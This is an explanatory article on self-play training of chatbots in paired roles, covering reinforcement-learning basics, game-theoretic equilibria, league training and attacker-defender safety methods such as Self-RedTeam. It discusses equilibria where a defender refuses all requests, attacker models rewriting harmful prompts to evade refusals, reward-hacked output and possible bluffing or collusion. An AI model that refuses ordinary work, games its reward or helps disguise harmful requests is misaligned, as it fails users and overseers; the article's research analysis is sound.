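# Self-play between chatbots with different roles: how it improves them and how it fails

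## What is self-play between chatbots with different roles?

Self-play is a method of training in which a model's opponents or partners are copies of itself or other models that learn alongside it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition that covers only copies and past versions of the learner. The wider definition is more useful for chatbots because researchers often train two or three different language models on conversations with one another. Each chatbot has a role, such as attacking or defending, or writing problems or solving them. After the chatbots talk, a program or a judge scores the result, and training uses the scores to change how each one replies in future conversations. Much of the appeal is that self-play could provide more training data. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues,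 2026) argues that good human-written training data is running short and that models could generate some of the missing experience themselves.

### Policy, reward and the KL penalty

The chatbots learn from the scores through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room temperature (the state), turns the heater on or off (the action) and gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target (the reward). Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward, and after many attempts the heater comes on when the room is cold.

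For a chatbot, the state is all the text in the conversation so far, including its instructions, and the action is a reply. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make replies more likely when they earn more reward than expected and less likely when they earn less. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the expected reward.

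Lambert points out that in standard training from human feedback, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. In self-play, each chatbot's reply becomes part of the other's next prompt, so what each one learns from changes as the other improves. The reward often comes only at the end of the conversation, so the designer has to decide how much of it to assign to each reply.

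A policy that chases reward with nothing to hold it back can end up producing text that scores well and is useless to a reader. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and badly wrong. The usual brake is the KL penalty, a charge on the reward that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model:

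$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *y* a reply, *r* the reward, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference model, typically the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Suppose the policy gives a reply a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.02. The difference of the logarithms is log 10, about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty reduces the reward by 0.23. There is no penalty if both models give the reply the same probability. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how much it can change to increase the reward.

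Most training from human feedback still used the KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. Self-play researchers vary more in whether and how they use it. The algorithm in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) keeps the initial model as the reference throughout, while Zeng, Wu and colleagues trained teams of chatbots without an explicit KL penalty in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026).

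### From board games to conversations

Self-play became known through board games. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained TD-Gammon, a neural network for backgammon, on games against itself. By 1993, after 1.5 million games, it played just below the level of the best humans, and tournament players later adopted some of its opening moves. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Self-play suits both games unusually well because the two sides see the same board and have the same goal, so a copy makes a natural opponent, and the rules determine who won. Open-ended conversation has neither matching sides nor rules that determine a winner, so researchers have to invent the roles and a way to score them.

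The roles are asymmetric when they differ in goal, information, permitted moves or ability. Goals can differ without being directly opposed. For example, in a pair of chatbots that write software, one may earn reward for code that works and the other for tests that are correct. Information differs when one player knows a secret, such as a hidden word. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system with different permitted moves, in which a single model alternates between planting bugs in a program and repairing them. Copies of the same network start out equally able, so a difference in ability has to be added, for example by giving one player a larger network or sole access to a search engine.

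### One network or several

A single model can play every role. The roles then share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and the text they see. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a software framework for training groups of chatbots, supports this setup as well as two others: giving each role its own model, or sharing a model only among related roles. Giving each role its own model allows the most specialisation but uses the most memory and computing.

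Whether the roles share a model determines what each network learns from. In *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shared model gets one joint update from the pooled replies of all roles, while separate models each learn only from their own role's replies. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* uses a shared model. Its algorithm adds the solver's training loss to a weighted loss for the task-setter, the role that writes the solver's problems, and changes a single set of weights to reduce the sum.

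In direct comparisons, training a separate policy for each role has worked somewhat better than training one shared policy. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one role searched for documents and the other wrote answers. The shared policy was slightly ahead at first, perhaps because training on each role also helped the other, but the separate policies then overtook it and kept widening their lead. Zeng and colleagues compared the two arrangements across three kinds of teamwork, three model sizes, and both mathematics and code. Separate policies learned faster and usually reached a higher peak.

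Part of the reason was that the training procedure averaged the loss over the words of each reply. This gave roles with short outputs, such as a verdict, far more than an equal share of influence on the shared weights, so the roles that did the solving learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues corrected the weighting, the shared policy learned as fast as the separate ones, reached the same peak, and declined after it as they did. The way the loss is averaged can therefore skew a comparison between one network and several unless it is corrected.

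These results also call for caution because "separate" in both studies meant separate small add-ons to one frozen network, and Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The roles cooperated, so the results may not hold for opponents. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the better choice depends on the task. Apart from learning speed, sharing weights may affect whether the players collude.

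### A training round in Adversarial Taboo

An early and unusually well-documented example is the word game Adversarial Taboo. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used it to train two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. The attacker receives a target word that the defender cannot see, and wins if the defender says it unknowingly. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but must not say it. The defender wins by announcing the word correctly, but has only one guess and loses if it is wrong. If nobody has won after five turns, the game is a tie. The two roles have different goals, information and permitted moves, but equal ability, because the same network plays both with different instructions.

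The models of the time could not reliably follow these rules. Cheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 play the game against itself on 30,000 words and trained each model to imitate the winner's moves, with a KL penalty that kept it close to the original model. The trained models then began self-play.

Each round starts with a frozen copy of the current model playing both roles, in one game for each word on a list drawn from the 50,000 most frequent English words. In a sample game from the LLaMA model after imitation, the word was "momentum". The attacker asked what physics brought to mind, and the defender named gravity, force, energy and motion. The attacker then asked which property of a ball at constant speed keeps it going in the same direction. The defender lost by answering that it was the ball's momentum.

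A short program decides the winner by searching the transcript for the target word, its plural and its forms in other tenses. This kind of check is called a verifier, and it does not depend on any model's opinion. It takes little compute and is consistent, but it counts only those exact forms. In a sample game with the word "vaccine", the defender said "vaccination" in its first reply, which did not count as a slip, and later won with a correct guess.

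**The reward.** The attacker's total is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and the defender's total is the same number with the opposite sign. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. (Whether training in such a game approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its policy alone, is a further question, as is the use of a league of past and specialised opponents in place of one current copy.) Later moves probably mattered more to the result, so they get more of the credit. For turn *t* of a game with *T* turns, the winner's reward is

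$$r_t=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\,T-t}}{1-\gamma^{\,T+1}},\qquad \gamma=0.8$$

In a two-turn game like the one above, this gives the attacker 0.33 for its first question and 0.41 for its second, which add up to 0.74, not the intended 1. The exponent in the denominator, *T* + 1, looks like a mistake. If it were *T*, the shares would be 0.44 and 0.56. With either exponent, the attacker earns more per move from a quick win than from a slow one.

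**The weight update.** Cheng and colleagues sorted the finished games by winner. From the games that the attacker won, the model learned only the attacker's moves, and from the defender's wins only the defender's. They dropped the losers' moves because training on negative advantages had proved unstable and had damaged the model's general command of language. The attacker's half of the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attacker wins}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(u_t)}{\bar\pi(u_t)}\,\hat A_t-\beta_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\bar\pi\big)\right]$$

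where *u_t* is the attacker's reply at turn *t*, π_θ the model as it changes, π̄ the frozen copy that played the games, and Â_t the advantage. The defender's half has the same form. To reduce the loss, the model must give the winning replies more probability than the frozen copy gave them.

Two details affect how far this method can be trusted. First, Cheng and colleagues set the advantage equal to the reward, assuming that equally skilled players have equal chances of winning from every position. That is doubtful in an asymmetric game, because one side may have the easier job, and a defender with three good clues is better placed than one with none. Second, the KL term at this stage compares the model with its copy from the start of the round, not with the original model, so it limits the size of each step but not the total distance over several rounds. To preserve ordinary conversation,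 Cheng and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards the model for reproducing answers from a set of 52,000 general instructions.

They ran three such rounds. On eight benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, LLaMA's average score (a geometric mean) rose from 49.2 before any training to 50.2 after imitation and 52.6 after the third round. Baichuan's rose from 54.2 to 55.5 and then 56.8. Models that received the imitation stage followed by ordinary fine-tuning on the general instructions reached 51.2 and 55.8, so self-play itself seems to have contributed about 1.4 points for LLaMA and one for Baichuan. Baichuan's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8 over the course of training.

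Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA on two guessing games without an adversary, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, and its average scores fell below the untrained model's. They credit the adversarial format for the difference. But these two games also cover a much narrower range of topics, as they acknowledge for Guess My City, which weakens the evidence for that explanation.

The models won the game more often against GPT-4 with each round. Their games and replies also became shorter, as expected from a reward that favours quick wins. Cheng and colleagues warned that the models might have learned to bluff or cheat, but did not examine whether they had.

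*Search Self-play* (2025) later criticized the method because it was limited to a simple word game and updated only on batches of games collected in advance. By then, other groups were training chatbots on one another's output in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Yu and colleagues found in late 2026 that most studies were still limited to fields where a verifier can check the answer.

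### Four families of roles

The phrase "asymmetric self-play" predates this work on chatbots. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 2017 proposal and to later research on robot arms, in which one agent set tasks and earned a reward when the other failed at them. For language models, they changed the rule so that the task-setter earns nothing for a problem that is too hard or too easy. Cooperation needs a different kind of reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained a coder and a tester as partners, each received a team reward plus a reward for its own part. The table sorts the roles by what the players do to or for each other. Adversarial Taboo belongs in its first row, with the target word as the "bad" response.

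| Roles | Goal of each role | Usual source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | The attacker tries to provoke a bad response; the defender tries to respond safely and still be useful | A judge model or a fixed rule scores the defender's response, often with opposite signs for the two players |
| Task-setter and solver | The task-setter writes problems of suitable difficulty; the solver answers them | Solver: a verifier, or agreement among its own attempts. Task-setter: how often the solver succeeds |
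| Proposer, critic and judge | The proposer offers an answer; the critic argues against it; the judge decides | Proposer and critic: the judge's decision. Judge: known correct answers, where these exist |
| Cooperating partners | All work towards one result, such as a program that runs | The quality of the joint result, sometimes with a separate reward for each partner's share |

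## What does self-play optimise?

Self-play trains a chatbot to score well against its current opponents under whatever scoring rule the designers wrote. A chatbot can do this without being good at its job, because its current opponents may be unrepresentative of those it will meet later or the rule may leave out something important. Game theory has useful remedies for unrepresentative opponents when two players have exactly opposite goals, but it has none for a bad scoring rule.

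Let *u*(π, σ) be the average score of policy π against opponent σ. Each training step changes π to raise *u*(π, σ) for the current σ. In self-play this objective changes as the opponent learns, whereas it would stay the same against a static opponent. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes this as mastering a sequence of objectives instead of a single one chosen in advance.

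A moving target has a real advantage. Suppose each player *v* has a skill rating *f*(*v*), and the chance of winning depends only on the difference in ratings, as in the Elo system for chess:

$$P(v \text{ beats } w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(f(v)-f(w))}}$$

A learner far ahead of a static opponent wins almost every game, so a small improvement barely changes its win rate and training gets little signal. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time, and this is where a small improvement changes the win rate most.

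This argument assumes that skill is a single number. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so if each version beats its predecessor, it also beats all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player zero-sum game with interchangeable sides splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out. Most games contain both parts.

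### Best response, equilibrium and the minimax value

A best response to an opponent is a policy that scores as high as possible against it, so in a Nash equilibrium each player's policy is a best response to the other's. In a two-player zero-sum game, a cautious first player looks for the policy with the best worst case, and a cautious second player tries to hold the first player's best case down. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that if each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random, both arrive at the same number:

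$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\sigma)=v$$

This number *v* is the minimax value. A first player with an equilibrium policy averages at least *v* against anyone, including opponents that never appeared in training. This is because the opponent can't raise its own score at equilibrium by switching policy, and its gain is exactly the first player's loss, so it can't lower the first player's score either. If a game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and a player's policy from one works equally well against an opponent's policy from another.

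Outside two-player zero-sum games, an opponent can hurt a player while also hurting itself, so an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from an opponent that departs from the equilibrium. Different equilibria can also give players different payoffs, and policies taken from two of them may work badly together, particularly in games with shared goals. With three players, the protection can fail even if all the payoffs sum to zero, because two players can combine against the third. A task-setter and a solver whose rewards aren't opposites therefore have no such guarantee, and neither do a proposer, critic and judge.

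Equilibria in these games are also harder to compute. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) notes that the time needed to find an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games grows only polynomially with the number of policies, while the general problem belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the theorem describes the equilibrium and doesn't say that training will get there.

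### Two disguises and two filters

Suppose an attacker can disguise a harmful request as a story or as computer code, and a defender can apply a story filter or a code filter. Each picks without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the probability that the attack succeeds, which the attacker tries to maximise and the defender tries to minimise.

| | Story filter | Code filter |
|---|---|---|
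| Story disguise | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Code disguise | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When the attacker uses the story disguise and the defender uses the story filter, attacks succeed 10% of the time. The attacker's best response is to switch to code, which raises the rate to 70%. The defender then switches to the code filter, which brings it back to 10%. The attacker returns to stories, and the defender returns to the story filter. Each of these four switches was the best response to the current opponent, but neither player has improved.

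The cycle also appears when one model plays both roles. Suppose two versions of the model attack each other once, and each version's score is its own success rate minus the other's. A version with the code disguise and the story filter beats one with the story disguise and the story filter by 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The winner then loses by 0.6 to a version with the code disguise and the code filter. That version loses to one with the story disguise and the code filter, which loses to the version with the story disguise and the story filter. A researcher who compared each version only with the one before would see four clear improvements in a row, despite ending with the same version they started with.

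If the attacker uses the story disguise with probability *p*, its success rate is 0.7 − 0.6*p* against the story filter and 0.1 + 0.6*p* against the code filter. The defender will pick the filter with the lower rate, so the attacker does best by making the two rates equal, at *p* = ½. By the same calculation, the defender does best by using each filter half the time. At this equilibrium the attacker succeeds with probability 0.4, which is the value of the game. If the defender instead used the story filter 80% of the time, an attacker that always used the code disguise would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

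A single language model can play the 50/50 mixture by giving both options equal probability, but training doesn't push it towards that mixture. If the defender favours the story filter even slightly, the attacker's best response is to use code every time.

A KL penalty reduces these swings. If the attacker's reference model uses the two disguises equally often and the defender always uses the story filter, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty chooses code with odds of *e*^(0.6/β) to 1. With β = 0.1 that is about 400 to 1, so the players still swing back and forth. With β = 1 it is 1.8 to 1, so the attacker stays close to an even split. The penalty keeps the attacker near the right mix here only because the reference model happened to start there.

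### When the defender can refuse everything

Now suppose the defender has a third option, which is to refuse every message. Refusing stops all attacks, but the defender loses *c*, compared with 1 for a successful attack. The attacker gains *c* when the defender refuses, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Suppose the defender refuses with probability *r* and uses its filters the rest of the time. However it divides its time between the filters, one of the disguises succeeds against them at a rate of at least 0.4. The best worst-case loss it can achieve is therefore

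$$L(r)=r\,c+(1-r)\times 0.4$$

If *c* is below 0.4, the loss falls as *r* rises, so the defender always refuses. If *c* is above 0.4, the loss rises with *r* and the defender never refuses. A change in *c* from 0.41 to 0.39 turns a chatbot that answers everything that passes its filter into one that answers nothing. (At exactly 0.4 every amount of refusal is equally good.)

The minimax guarantee holds on both sides of the threshold. With *c* = 0.39, no attacker can make the defender lose more than 0.39, but the chatbot is useless because it refuses everything. The game contains no ordinary users, so only the designer's choice of *c* accounts for the harm of refusing them. A designer who forgot about them would in effect set *c* to zero, making total refusal the correct solution of the game as written. Total refusal also stops the attacker from learning, since it earns *c* whichever disguise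 it uses.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, found a similar problem in Self-RedTeam, a published method for training a chatbot against attacks. In their account of its game, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a refusal and 0 or more for any other safe reply. An equilibrium guarantees safe replies within the game, but a defender that always refuses can be part of one. So can an ideal defender that refuses harmful requests and helps with all the others. At equilibrium, the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply can earn more than 0, so both defenders earn 0. They differ only on harmless prompts, which this attacker never sends. The result doesn't show that training actually ends in blanket refusal.

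### Averaging over past play

In the filter cycle, the attacker spends half its time on each disguise and the defender half its time on each filter. The average of their past policies is therefore the equilibrium, although no single version plays it. George Brown's fictitious play, proposed in 1951, uses this kind of averaging. In every round, each player chooses a best response to an opponent who picks one of their past moves at random. The players still switch back and forth, but each new move changes the averages less. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages converge to an equilibrium. Fictitious self-play applies this to learning agents by training each one against an equal mixture of all past opponents.

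The guarantee covers the average of the models produced during training, but developers usually release the last one. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) acknowledges this gap for a method of fine-tuning language models. Its convergence proof applies to the average over training, while its experiments evaluate the final model. The last model can be much easier to exploit than the average. In the filter game, the last defender might use only the story filter, and an attacker that exploited this would succeed 70% of the time instead of 40%. To get the benefit of the average, a developer would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each conversation, or train a single model to imitate the mixture.

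### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, however poor it was. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a growing set of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average scores in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game, in which a move is the choice of a stored policy, and compute a mixture for each player.
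3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against the other's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the sets.

The mixture chosen in step 2 determines the training method. Equal weights give fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a chain of best responses, like the one that went in circles above. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, an older method that solves the filter game quickly. If the attacker starts with the story disguise and the defender with the story filter, the attacker adds the code disguise, the defender responds with the code filter, and the table is complete. Its equilibrium is 50/50, and the process stops because no new policy can improve on it.

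In larger games, a policy trained only against equilibrium mixtures gets no practice in situations that those mixtures never produce, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every stored policy some minimum chance of being the opponent. Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation, because each entry requires many conversations. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders the table has 400 entries, and a third role with 20 policies would raise that to 8,000. The equilibrium also takes into account only the policies in the table. For example, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

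In experiments on two highly cyclic games, in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields, every version of PSRO tested did much better than plain self-play. Weighting the opponents in the population equally worked about as well as using the Nash mixture. The best results came from a variant that trained agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, which kept the population varied.

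### The AlphaStar league

The best-known large application of these ideas is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map. As in rock-paper-scissors, each kind of army beats some kinds and loses to others. According to DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. The designers compared their solution to practising with a friend who tries to expose your weaknesses and doesn't care about beating anyone else.

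*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league with three types of agent. All the agents begin as imitations of human players, and the league regularly saves frozen copies of them as future opponents.

- **Main agents** are the ones meant for use. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all the frozen players. The other 15% are against old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
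- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its human-imitating start.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They play against all the frozen players, and the league resets them only some of the time.

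An exploiter may be easy to beat and still serve its purpose, which is to force the main agents to fix a particular flaw.

A main agent playing past opponents faces the hardest ones most often. If agent *A* beats opponent *B* with probability *x*, the league selects *B* with a probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*k*. With *k* = 2, an opponent that *A* beats half the time gets 25 times as many games as one it beats 90% of the time. This weighting moves training from the average case towards the worst case. If a league weighted 100 opponents equally, always losing to one of them would lower an agent's average win rate by only one percentage point, so the agent could ignore that opponent.

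Vinyals and colleagues used shorter training runs without exploiters to compare four ways of choosing opponents. Elo measures strength against a separate set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against the past version that was hardest for it to beat, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
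| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

With plain self-play, the agent learned fast but forgot a lot. Playing against all past versions equally often prevented most of the forgetting but made the agent far weaker, partly because it played many games against opponents it already beat almost every time. Combining the two methods gave the advantages of both. Adding main exploiters then raised the Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

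Human data mattered even more. Without any human data, the rating was 149. Starting from a model trained to imitate humans raised it to 1,020, and adding a KL penalty towards that model raised it to 1,400. All these comparisons used one map and one match-up, so they are a guide to which parts mattered, not a general measurement.

The full league trained 12 agents for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server. Older players had little weight in the league's equilibrium, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies. But the agents played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly test whether a person could learn to exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly.

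### When is a population large enough?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation of why populations work in some games and fail in others. They picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top. Height is skill, and width is the number of different styles at that skill level that beat one another in cycles. The spinning top is very wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, because few strategies are excellent and few lose to all the others.

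In the simplest version, the top consists of layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose training keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats all the current ones. If the population already contains a whole layer, a strategy that beats all of it must come from a higher layer. If some of the layer's strategies are missing, the new strategy may be one of those, and training can circle within the layer forever. The population therefore has to be at least as large as the widest layer it must pass through. In practice, nobody can measure that width without working through the entire game, so the result is more useful for explaining why training succeeded than for predicting whether it will.

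The middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. A player following one of these strategies encodes an identity number in its opening moves, decodes the opponent's number from theirs, and then wins or resigns according to a prearranged list. Even in tic-tac-toe, it is possible to construct 47 strategies with any chosen pattern of wins and losses among them. Players in a conversation can exchange far more such signals before anyone has won. But these strategies are contrived, since they involve losing to some opponents on purpose, and the proof doesn't imply that ordinary training would find them.

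Czarnecki and colleagues tested this picture by sampling about 1,000 agents of varying strength, including some that tried to lose, for most of their games and simulating learning with populations of different sizes. In the games that people actually play, small populations cycled between strategies, but above a critical size almost all runs reached the best strategies. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among mid-rated players.

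Some artificial games behaved differently. In a purely transitive game, a population of one was enough. In the disc game, each agent is a point on a disc and beats every agent less than half a turn ahead of it in one direction, and no population was large enough to stop the cycling. The filter game resembles the disc game because each of its four fixed combinations of disguise and filter beats one of the others, loses to one and ties with one. No combination is best, so only a random mixture is safe from exploitation.

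If a chatbot's game is shaped like a spinning top, learning from human text first should help, because the chatbot then starts self-play at a high skill level, where the layers are narrow. This would fit the large effect of human data in AlphaStar. If the game has no narrow top, a bigger population won't remove the cycles, and the developer needs a mixture. Czarnecki and colleagues studied board games, video games and a few abstract games, so their results don't show which shape conversational games have.

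### Replaying past opponents

Chatbots do cycle in practice. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes task-setters that had to vary their problems within each batch but could repeat themselves across batches. They cycled between the same types of problem from one round to the next.

A pool of old opponents is a remedy that needs far fewer resources than a full league. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), which trains game-playing agents, picks one frozen opponent for each game. It chooses the latest version with a fixed probability and divides the remaining probability equally among the older ones. Raising the fixed probability keeps up the competitive pressure but reduces the variety of opponents.

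*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replaying past opponents helps, using a language model that wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. When each program was developed against a single fixed opponent, the programs together beat or tied 283 of 294 human-written ones, but a typical program beat only about 28%. The researchers then ran many rounds in which each new program had to face all its predecessors at once. Over these rounds, the programs became better all-rounders against human-written programs that had played no part in their development, and separate runs produced increasingly similar behaviour. The experiment supports replay as a way to choose opponents, but it doesn't show that replay improves a chatbot's own training, because the language model itself never changed.

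The blog post *an ai alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* argues that training a proposer and a critic through debate requires a policy that performs well in the worst case, while standard algorithms only maximise reward against the current opponent. In a small test, its author trained neural networks to play tic-tac-toe in three ways. With no replay, the two players learned only from each other's current versions, and training was unstable and gave the worst results. In the second version, each player trained on its average score against four versions drawn at random from the opponent's history, and progress was mostly smooth, with sudden jumps and collapses. In the third version, which worked best, each player again met four past opponents but trained only against the one that did best against it.

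The ranking is consistent with AlphaStar's emphasis on hard opponents, but the experiment was tiny and involved no language, debate or judge. According to the post, storing many past versions of a large language model also takes a lot of space. Training small add-ons to a frozen network would reduce the storage needed, since only the add-ons would have to be saved for each version.

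## How do an attacker and a defender train each other?

Developers usually teach a chatbot to resist misuse by training it on a fixed list of harmful requests. People then invent new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past that training, and the developers patch the model again. In attacker-defender self-play, a second chatbot looks for the jailbreaks and keeps learning as the defender improves. As in the refusal game above, the defender may become safe by refusing everyone.

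### A training round in Self-RedTeam

Most later researchers compare their results with Self-RedTeam, a method from 2025 in which one model plays both roles with shared weights. Its developers trained four ordinary open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a fifth model, a Llama without its safety training. A round has five steps:

1. The program draws a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds are plainly harmful requests and half are harmless.
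2. Half of each group goes straight to the defender, and the attacker rewrites the rest. A harmful seed must stay harmful and on topic but become harder to refuse. A harmless seed must stay harmless but look suspicious.
3. The attacker reasons in private before writing its prompt. The defender sees only the prompt.
4. The defender also reasons in private, then replies.
5. A judge model called WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender does well by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker's reward is the opposite. Extra rewards outside this zero-sum core encourage both players to keep to the required format and the attacker to stay faithful to the seed.

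The rewards then update the single model in both roles. The developers normalise the advantages separately for each role, which they found particularly important. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 keeps the model near its starting point. A run takes two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors.

Reinforcement learning alone made ordinary conversation worse. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers with those of a strong reference model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate fell from 37% to 21%. The developers therefore also trained the model to imitate its own original answers to 30,000 ordinary prompts. This raised the win rate to 38% but reversed some of the gain in safety.

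### What the safety theorem guarantees

Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the judge's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*. It is −1 if the reply is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe. The attacker's policy π_A chooses the prompts, the defender's policy π_D chooses the replies, and they pull the average score in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

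According to the theorem behind Self-RedTeam, the defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The proof is by contradiction. If the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, an attacker that sent only that prompt would hold the defender's average score to −1, and the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could raise its average to 0 or more by refusing every prompt, which contradicts the assumption that the two were at an equilibrium.

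A reply counts as safe here if the judge model labels it safe, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. The developers also acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one.

The proof assumes that the defender has one fixed reply to each prompt, but a chatbot usually picks its replies at random. With random replies, equilibrium guarantees only that the average score for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the defender answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time, scoring −1, and gives a safe, helpful answer worth 0.5 the other 90%. Its average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35. An attacker that can hold the average to 0 with other prompts has no reason to send this one, so the defender can still answer it unsafely 10% of the time at equilibrium.

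*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with a stricter condition, subgame perfection. The defender must give a best possible reply to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it. If a refusal always scores at least 0, every reply such a defender might give is safe. But the defender gets no practice on prompts it never sees, so training is even less likely to satisfy this condition than the original condition.

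The game that Self-RedTeam trains on also has extra rewards that the theorem's game lacks. The developers treat these rewards as constraints on the players, such as a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and write that the theorem then applies unchanged. But the theorem's proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this rule forbids. The proof would need a different fallback, such as a defender that is safe against the same attacker and still answers harmless requests.

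### Is refusing everything an equilibrium?

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender is useful. La Malfa and colleagues showed that a defender that always refuses can also be part of an equilibrium, provided that answering the attacker's prompts never gives it a higher average reward than refusing.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends the result to attacks spread over several messages. If the game scores only malicious conversations, a defender that always refuses gets the best possible score, and it forms an equilibrium with any attacker that responds optimally. The paper instead proposes requiring zero safety failures first, then looking among the defenders that meet this requirement for the one that is most helpful to harmless users in the worst case.

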